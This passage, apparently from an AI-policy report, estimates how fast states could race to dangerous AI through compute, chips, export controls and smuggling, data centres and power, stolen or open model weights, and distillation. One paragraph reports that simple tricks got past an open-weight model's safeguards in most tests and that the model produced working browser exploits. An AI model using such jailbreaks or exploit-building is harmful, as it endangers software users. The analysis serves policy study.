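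The result depends on the utilisation and peak speed used in the formula. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 15%, the 58-day run takes 154 days. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, which is about twice the figure in the example. A developer who could train entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation would halve all the times in the table. Chip counts and speeds must use the same number format, or the answer can be wrong by a factor of two.

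For the largest powers, the computation needed for the main run is hardly an obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that a US national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At the slower speed in the example, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in the same period. They would still complete 10^27 FLOP in roughly a day if anyone could make that many chips work together as a single system.

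Training after the main run uses chips less efficiently. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of the chips' peak speed for useful work, though their appendix uses a lower range of 1% to 10%. If a developer used a tenth as much arithmetic for reinforcement learning as for the main run, at 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the reinforcement learning would take 40% as long as the main run, or 23 days on 500,000 chips.

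### What experiments cost

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Before it, the developer tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with each company's total research and development (R&D) spending on computing. The last column below converts their shares into time, assuming that the final run takes 58 days and that all the other work uses the same 500,000 chips.

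| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Time for the other R&D work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 18 months |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about 14 months |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about 7 months |

The totals for the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, come from their filings to list shares in Hong Kong. The cost of the final runs is estimated from the FLOP each model took, likely utilisation and a chip price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

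Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of computation performed, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Spending is probably the better measure for estimating a schedule, because idle chips still cost the company money and are unavailable for other work.

A state in a hurry could probably do better than the last column suggests. The companies' R&D spending also covers other products and work towards later models, and a follower who knows what worked for the leader can skip many of the failures. If followers can avoid much of this work, final training runs should make up a larger share of their computing. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's was at the frontier, and three companies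 are too few to show whether the prediction holds generally.

A government could also give researchers the chips that now serve customers, but the gain would be limited. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of this is estimated to have gone on serving customers. If R&D took the rest, redirecting all the customer-serving chips would increase the computing available to Anthropic's researchers by at most about half.

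### Research elasticity

Half as much computing again would not make research half as fast again. Experiments that run side by side cannot build on each other's results, and researchers usually try their most promising ideas first. Economists describe the relationship with an elasticity, written ε:

Speed of research = productivity × (research compute)^ε

If ε is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed. If ε is one half, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. In that case, redirecting the customers' chips would make Anthropic's research about 22% faster and cut a 12-month programme to just under 10 months.

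The choice of ε matters much more for a state with far fewer chips than the leader. Suppose a leading developer could do the necessary research in 12 months, and a state tries to repeat it with a tenth of the compute and equally good people.

| Research elasticity | Speed compared with the leader | Time for the same research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 38 months |
| 0.75 | 18% | 67 months |
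| 1 | 10% | 120 months |

The main training run would take ten times as long in every row. A limit on chips therefore slows training proportionally, but slows research by less unless the elasticity ε is 1. The higher the elasticity, the more a government cap on chips would lengthen breakout times.

There is little evidence on which row is right. Gan's model uses an elasticity of one half, but Gan assumed that value rather than estimating it, and the equations allow any value above zero and up to 1. Developers put most of their R&D computing into work other than final runs, which they would be unlikely to do if that work did little for their progress. This is some evidence against a very low value. But a company with enough money and a fear of its rivals would also spend heavily on experiments at an elasticity of one half, so the spending figures don't determine the value.

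The disagreement is about which kind of discovery matters. If the important improvements help only at high compute, researchers need many chips to find and confirm them, and the elasticity is high. If they work at any scale, a good team can find them on a small cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* finds both kinds and concludes that hardware limits could slow progress but would not prevent all of it. This is a reason to doubt the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't help decide between the other rows.

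### Why the last part of the path is shorter

Productivity, the other term in the equation, also changes, because AI models help with the research that produces their successors. Gan's 18-month path from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses all scientists combines a tenfold speed-up of this kind with compute that doubles every six months. Under the equations, the four quarters of that path take about 11, 4, 2 and 1 months.

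Some of this acceleration comes from a growing supply of chips, which a racing state under an embargo would not have. With a fixed stock of chips, the same equations give about 15, 9, 5 and 3 months, or 32 in all. The second half still takes only about a quarter of the total. As with enrichment, though for a different reason, most of the work comes early, so a state that has stopped halfway along the scale would need much less than half the total time to finish.

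Barnett and Scher write that if states already have AI that can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute, and countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones. They add that verifying that a country has done so looks difficult.

The more AI speeds up research, the shorter the last part of the path becomes. Gan's factor of ten for this speedup is also an assumption. The results below are for different values of that factor, with compute growing as before.

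| Speed-up from AI by the end of the path | Whole path | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 23 months | 5½ months |
| 10 times | 18 months | 3 months |
| 30 times | 15 months | 1½ months |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the time needed for the whole path halves, while the time for its second half shrinks almost sixfold. Breakout time is therefore not very sensitive to the speed-up for a state that starts from a low level of capability, but depends almost entirely on it for a state that starts near the end of the path.

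The speed-up is hard to measure because research includes a lot of waiting. Suppose thinking and coding take up 60% of a project's time, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 40%. An AI that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 2.2 times as fast. A trial that timed programmers on short tasks would leave out the waiting and give a factor of ten. A better test would give similar teams the same research goal and the same chips, let only some of them use AI, and compare how long they take. The companies' self-improvement ratings only place a model in a category, which isn't enough to choose a row in the table.

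Developers have strong reasons to raise the multiplier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is evidence of intent and doesn't give analysts a value for the multiplier, but they should expect any value they choose now to go out of date quickly.

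### Carrying the uncertainty through

Nearly every input is uncertain, so a single total would be misleading. An estimate can instead give each stage a low, a middle and a high value. For example, a state might run 500,000 H100-equivalents at scattered sites, enough for its experiments, and want another 500,000 at one new site for the main run.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilising | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
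| Obtaining chips | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Building and powering the site | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Research and experiments | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| Main training run | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
| Further training and testing | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout time | 9 months | 22 months | 55 months |

The low time for the site is that of the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre, and the middle time is that of the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, both from Finke. The high time comes from *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), an engineering study that estimates a developer could open a first off-grid site in about 24 months. The research times use the spending shares of MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. The main run requires 10^26, 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. The times for mobilising, chips and further training are illustrative guesses.

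The total runs from nine months to more than four and a half years, but this range overstates the uncertainty because the six stages are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. Each stage has a low, middle and high value, which makes 729 combinations. If the middle value is twice as likely as either of the others, and the stages vary independently, there is an 80% chance that the breakout takes between 20 and 47 months. The median is about 30 months.

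That median is eight months longer than the middle column of the table, and the state has only about a one-in-five chance of finishing within the 22 months shown there. The median is longer partly because the main run has to wait for the slowest of three stages. Each stage has only a one-in-four chance of taking its high value, but the chance that at least one does is 58%. It is also longer because most of the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones are. An analyst who adds up the most likely time for each stage will therefore tend to underestimate the breakout time.

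Denain and Wu handle the uncertainty in their spending estimates with a fuller version of this method, a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the answer, and repeats this 50,000 times to see how the answers spread. In each round they apply the same utilisation and the same chip price to every model, because market conditions affect all the models together. The stages of a breakout are similarly linked. An embargo could delay the site's generators as well as the chips, and a government that mobilises quickly is probably good at building too. These links make the extremes more likely, so the true range is wider than 20 to 47 months.

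Better information about how much compute the main run needs would narrow the estimate more than anything else, but inspectors cannot get it by counting chips. If analysts knew that the dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP, the full range would shrink from 9–55 months to 11–38 months.

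## How much do chips, data centres and power add to the time?

A state that already runs enough AI chips in one place, as the United States does, can begin its main training run as soon as its researchers know what to train, so chips, buildings and electricity add almost nothing to its breakout time. For other states the wait can be from a few weeks to several years, depending on who will sell to them and what they can make or take over at home.

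### Who holds the chips

No government publishes a count of AI chips, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which draw on chip makers' accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Adding up shipments gives a similar total. Nvidia will probably make chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents this year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter alone. The year-end total will probably be about 40 to 50 million.

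Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The last column below applies those shares to the world total.

| | Share of AI compute since 2022 | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 29–36 million |
| China | about 10% | 4–5 million |
| Everyone else | about 18% | 7–9 million |

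The American share of the world's AI computing power is still rising. A news report from Taiwan, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, cites Epoch AI's figure of 78% for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because so many of its chips are weaker models.

The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a stock of about 2 million. China would have to double that stock to reach 4 million by the end of 2026. Huawei, its largest maker of AI chips, will supply less than 900,000 of the difference, so the low end of the range looks safer than the high end. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters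 as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

All the figures have smaller problems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them, wherever the chips are, and leaves out smuggled chips. It mostly counts chips when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Even the low figure for China is large compared with what a breakout might need. At 40% utilisation, 4 million H100-equivalents would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a week. But China's chips are spread across many companies and sites, and a training run is much easier on chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The same run would take about 25 days at Colossus 2 and almost a year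 at Horinger.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and was using about 1.9 GW of power by the end of the year. If Emberson's growth rate held throughout, 500,000 H100-equivalents was about a third of the world's stock at the end of 2023 and is about 1% now. Growth may be slowing a little: *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

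### Buying, renting and smuggling

A state with the money and a willing seller can quickly buy 500,000 H100-equivalents for one new site. Nvidia produces that many in about eight days at its 2026 rate, so the buyer mainly waits for its place in the queue and for permission from the US government, whose export rules cover most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world.

American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory. The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to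 a million chips.

Beijing then let in some H200s but did not approve large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report described in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). If they are still there, the Chinese government could get all the chips in the example by approving their import, and a foreign embargo would come too late to stop it.

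Smaller buyers have a less secure supply, so a state's orders are a poor guide to how soon it will have its chips. Since November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

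Renting computing power avoids the wait for both chips and buildings. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres for years, and the main purpose of the November rule was to restrict this. The US Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says remote access had become a way around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Sellers now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

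"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. With that many, a company could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 38 days, but a run of 10^27 would take a century. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several that work as one, so it may still be possible to rent smaller amounts in unconnected places. That would be enough for many experiments but not for a large training run.

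Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. A state that had rented 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 58-day run in that time, though there is no sign that any Chinese company rents so many. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

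The rule could delay new Chinese models by months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the sources said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, though American companies' defences against distillation had already put it behind schedule. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

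Moonshot's estimate also implies what share of its computing power it rents. If the interval between releases depends on the speed of research, doubling the interval means research would go half as fast. Moonshot would have to lose half its computing power to slow down that much if the research elasticity is 1, and three-quarters if it is one half. The estimate comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off, so it is closer to a worst case than to a prediction. Developers also adapt. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Z.ai says it performs like models three or four times as large.

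Smuggling is slower. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. At that rate, smuggling 500,000 chips would take about 27 months. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

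More chips may be getting through now. Nanos and colleagues say that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's 2025 average of about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, that would be some 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate for the period to the end of 2025. Their figure rests partly on private data. Even if it is right, a state can't plan a breakout around a supply that customs officers may stop at any time. China is also an unusually large and well-connected buyer, so a smaller state would probably get fewer chips.

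### Making chips

A state fully controls its chip supply only if it makes the chips itself, and hardly any state could do that. Huawei has had difficulty even with a large industry and heavy government support behind it.

After a company designs a chip, a factory prints the design onto discs of silicon, called wafers, using lithography machines, which draw the circuits with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for the finest circuits, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore uses an older type and exposes the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

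Each chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The supply of HBM is now the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year. Half of them use slower memory instead, and Chinese manufacturers can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips.

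Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and the memory in a single unit, and a fault at this stage wastes all the parts inside. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. A state that runs short of advanced processors, memory or packaging cannot easily buy more elsewhere, because supplies of all three are under strain worldwide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so a government that ordered its factories in January to start more wafers would get no extra chips until June.

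Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of the four-year-old H100. All 1.5 million of this year's chips therefore come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The forecasts for later years depend mainly on memory:

| Huawei's source of memory | Year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM, foreign stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory | 2026 | 880,000 |
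| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | about 120,000 |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1 million |
| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | 2028 | about 11 million |
| Chinese HBM, on optimistic assumptions | 2030 | 12–18 million |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because it would take more than $40 billion worth of memory. It also expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so Huawei stays far behind in every row.

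Breakout time depends on how soon a state has enough chips, regardless of how many its rival has. At this year's rate, Huawei makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in about seven months. If it had only Chinese HBM from January 2027, and output grew steadily between the forecasts for 2026 and 2028, it would need about 15 months to make that many. Export controls that keep China at 1% of Nvidia's output could therefore be a great success in the race to build the larger AI industry and still leave a breakout little more than a year away.

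That assumes that a developer can train a large model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. However, the delivery company Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If a run can finish at all, poor software adds a fairly modest delay. Halving the utilisation would make a 58-day run take about two months longer.

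### Data centres and power

Data centres can go up quickly, but the build times of four and 12 months that Finke takes from Epoch AI are best cases. Four months is a record, and 12 months is only the planned time for a gigawatt site. Installing the chips and getting them to work together takes weeks or months more after delivery.

A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs about 560 MW at OpenAI's 1.1 kW each. Huawei's chips need more power. Horinger's computing equipment alone, without cooling, uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW each. A site built like Horinger with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need over a gigawatt and cost about $40 billion.

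The United States uses about 500 GW on average, so a 560 MW site would take around 0.1% of its power. China generates more than twice as much electricity, so it has enough power to run less efficient chips. In a smaller state that uses 5 GW on average, the same site would take 11% of the country's power, and the government would have to build new plants or switch something off.

Even a country with enough electricity may not be able to deliver it to the site quickly. In much of the United States and Europe, a grid connection of this size can take several years, because the operator may have to build new lines and substations first. Many developers generate power on site instead, usually with gas turbines, but these also have long waiting lists. The 24 months in the earlier breakout estimate is for an off-grid site of this kind.

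Companies have to accept these delays, but a government in a hurry may not have to. It could put its project at the front of the queue or take over a working data centre. It could also close an aluminium smelter, which can use several hundred megawatts, and build next to the existing grid connection, though the closure would be hard to hide. Commercial delays are therefore probably longer than those a state that has decided to race would face, at least if it is willing to do visible damage to its economy.

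### Which of them sets the total

Since only the slowest of the three counts, the table compares rough times in months for 500,000 H100-equivalents at one site, before installation.

| Case | Chips | Building | Power | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, existing site | 1 | 0 | 0 | Chips |
| United States, new off-grid site | 1 | 12 | 24 | Power |
| China, with the H200s from Hong Kong | 1 | 12 | under 12 | Building |
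| China, Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | 15 | 12 | under 12 | Chips |
| Smaller state, willing seller | 6 | 12 | 24 | Power |
| Smaller state, embargo | 27 or more | 12 | 24 | Chips |

Three of these figures are guesses: the one month to collect chips that a state already controls, the six months in an order queue, and the figure for Chinese power. The embargo row assumes that the smaller state smuggles chips as fast as China did, which is generous.

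Both of the large powers could meanwhile do the 14 months of research from the earlier example on chips they already have, so not all of this time adds to their breakout. On these figures, the Chinese government would lose no time in the Hong Kong case and one month with Huawei's chips. The smaller state would wait the full 24 or 27 months before its research could begin.

Analysts who think chips matter most point out that a government can order a data centre built and cut off other users of electricity, but it can't get chips by decree. Making them requires lithography machines, and China has been trying to build its own for years. These analysts tend to see chip sales as the greatest danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.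 Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei imply roughly the same.

People who see power as the main constraint are mostly thinking about the United States. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, expects American developers to face serious power shortages after 2030 that China will avoid. The contributor thinks China may also have mastered the most advanced lithography by then and could overtake the United States. Epoch AI's later date for Chinese lithography makes overtaking only slightly less likely, because both dates are guesses about a programme that China keeps largely secret. The idle H200s in Hong Kong show that a country can have chips without using them, although a government decision kept those chips idle, not a lack of electricity.

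A power shortage would limit how far the American industry can grow, but it would do much less to delay an American breakout, because existing sites already have power and the government could reassign them. Power and construction matter most for a state that can buy chips but lacks the powered data centres to run them, and a determined government has ways to shorten both delays. A chip shortage is harder to get around, and it delays the main training run as well as slowing the experiments that come before it.

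## How much do model weights, algorithms and skilled people change the time?

A state that obtains a finished model's weights can skip the training run, and nuclear policy has no good counterpart to this. Inspectors would notice the theft of part-enriched uranium because the stock would be short, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The nearest nuclear case is a stolen design. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge drawings from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, but Pakistan still had to build the machines and spend years enriching uranium. Theft of weights is also harder to reverse, because no inspector can confirm that a state has deleted every copy.

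Copying a model's weights is far easier than training the model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts the strongest open-weight model of late 2026 at 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 3 terabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download in under seven hours. The 10^27 FLOP training run in the earlier example takes about 700 million chip-hours, which would cost $1 billion to $2 billion at rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour. On OpenAI's 2024 spending pattern, the other R&D work would cost about nine times as much as the run.

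### What a copy gives and what it lacks

A state with the weights could use the model immediately, without the refusals and monitoring that customers face. It could also train the model further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 in July and about three months later had a new leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The model would probably shorten breakout time most by providing labour, since the state could put copies of it to work on its own AI research. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding one copy of a 3-terabyte model takes 38 of them. A state with 500,000 H100s could hold about 13,000 copies, each handling many requests at once, while a state with 1,000 could hold 26.

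The memory a model needs is a reason for treaties to limit chip memory as well as arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have too little memory to hold this model even at half a byte per parameter, but sixteen H200s have enough. The H200s would still count as 16 H100-equivalents because they have the same arithmetic speed.

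Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much time a copy saves a state. The table shows the time left until an AI surpasses all scientists, assuming a fixed stock of chips and a research elasticity of one half.

| Position of the copied model on Gan's scale | Time left with the leader's chips | Time left with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Automated Coder) | 32 months | 101 months |
| 0.25 | 17 months | 54 months |
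| 0.5 | 8 months | 25 months |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 9 months |

Starting with weights from the halfway point, rather than at the Automated Coder, saves the well-equipped state 24 months and the poorer one 76 months. Stealing weights therefore helps most when a state is short of chips, though such a state would still need two years to make progress that the leader could make in eight months.

These figures assume that the state's researchers know as much as the leader's, but they couldn't learn everything from the stolen file. It doesn't include the training data, the practice tasks, the code or the records of failed experiments. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Copying the file wouldn't give a state that feedback. A thief can run and adjust the model but may struggle to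 build its successor.

### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024, RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer its top target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

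The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below level 3. The difference hardly affects breakout time, because even level 3 security can't reliably stop a state.

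Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends roughly security level 4 once AI does AI research with almost no human involvement, and level 3 for systems slightly short of that, according to AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety plans. The site also sees little reason to think Google's security plans are credible. OpenAI has already given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, so OpenAI's security may soon be one level below what Google's framework recommends.

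Better security takes time and money. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same findings, says it could cost the companies heavily. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

If a state has good hackers, an analyst who looks only at its own laboratories will overestimate its breakout time, because the state may start from a stolen copy of the best model in the world. The developer might not know about the theft.

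### The open-weight minimum

States can download the best open-weight models, so they don't need to steal them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

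The gap changes with each release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. They trail by more in hacking, as Barry found in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute measured a similar gap of four to seven months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this was down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

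The true gap is probably larger than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of test questions and found open models four to six months behind on public sets but eight to ten months behind on private sets, which developers can't train for. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Even so, open weights give every state, including one with no AI industry, a minimum starting point, and no government can recall them. If every company deleted its strongest closed models, the best remaining models would be about three months behind them by Raschka's measure.

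This minimum already includes some dangerous abilities. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similar abilities in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. In another test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Uren (2026) had already concluded in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting one closed model no longer achieved much.

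The restriction was still useful because it gave defenders several months to repair software. GPT-6 Astra reached the next threshold, OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, in September 2026. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability around March or April 2027, and every state's breakout time for that end point will be zero. A halt that covered open releases could still prevent this, but only if it began before then.

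### What distillation adds

Distillation gives a developer some of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights. In the original method, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, the student learns both numbers. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs, but they can collect millions of its answers and train a student on those.

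Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, can cut training compute several-fold but probably not tenfold. The savings can be far greater on a single mathematics test, but a student that does well on one test may be poor at everything else. The student's size also matters. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics contest, against R1's 80%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

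Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for those student models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accused it of collecting. If distillation cut the computing needed by a factor of four, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could shorten its 290-day run to 73 days.

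People disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies may be able to stop direct collection fairly easily, but it is much harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with the models.

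Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, since it came out after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is a fair argument against total dependence, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, which is the stage where a stronger model's answers help most. Developers can also keep using answers they collected before the defences improved. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one source partly blamed on those defences, suggests that distillation matters to at least one company.

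Distillation brings a student model close to its teacher's ability but doesn't by itself take it further, which limits its use in a breakout. Companies could also cut off a state's access to their models if it had openly decided to race. The state could still distil from open-weight models, whose full output probabilities anyone can see.

### How fast methods improve

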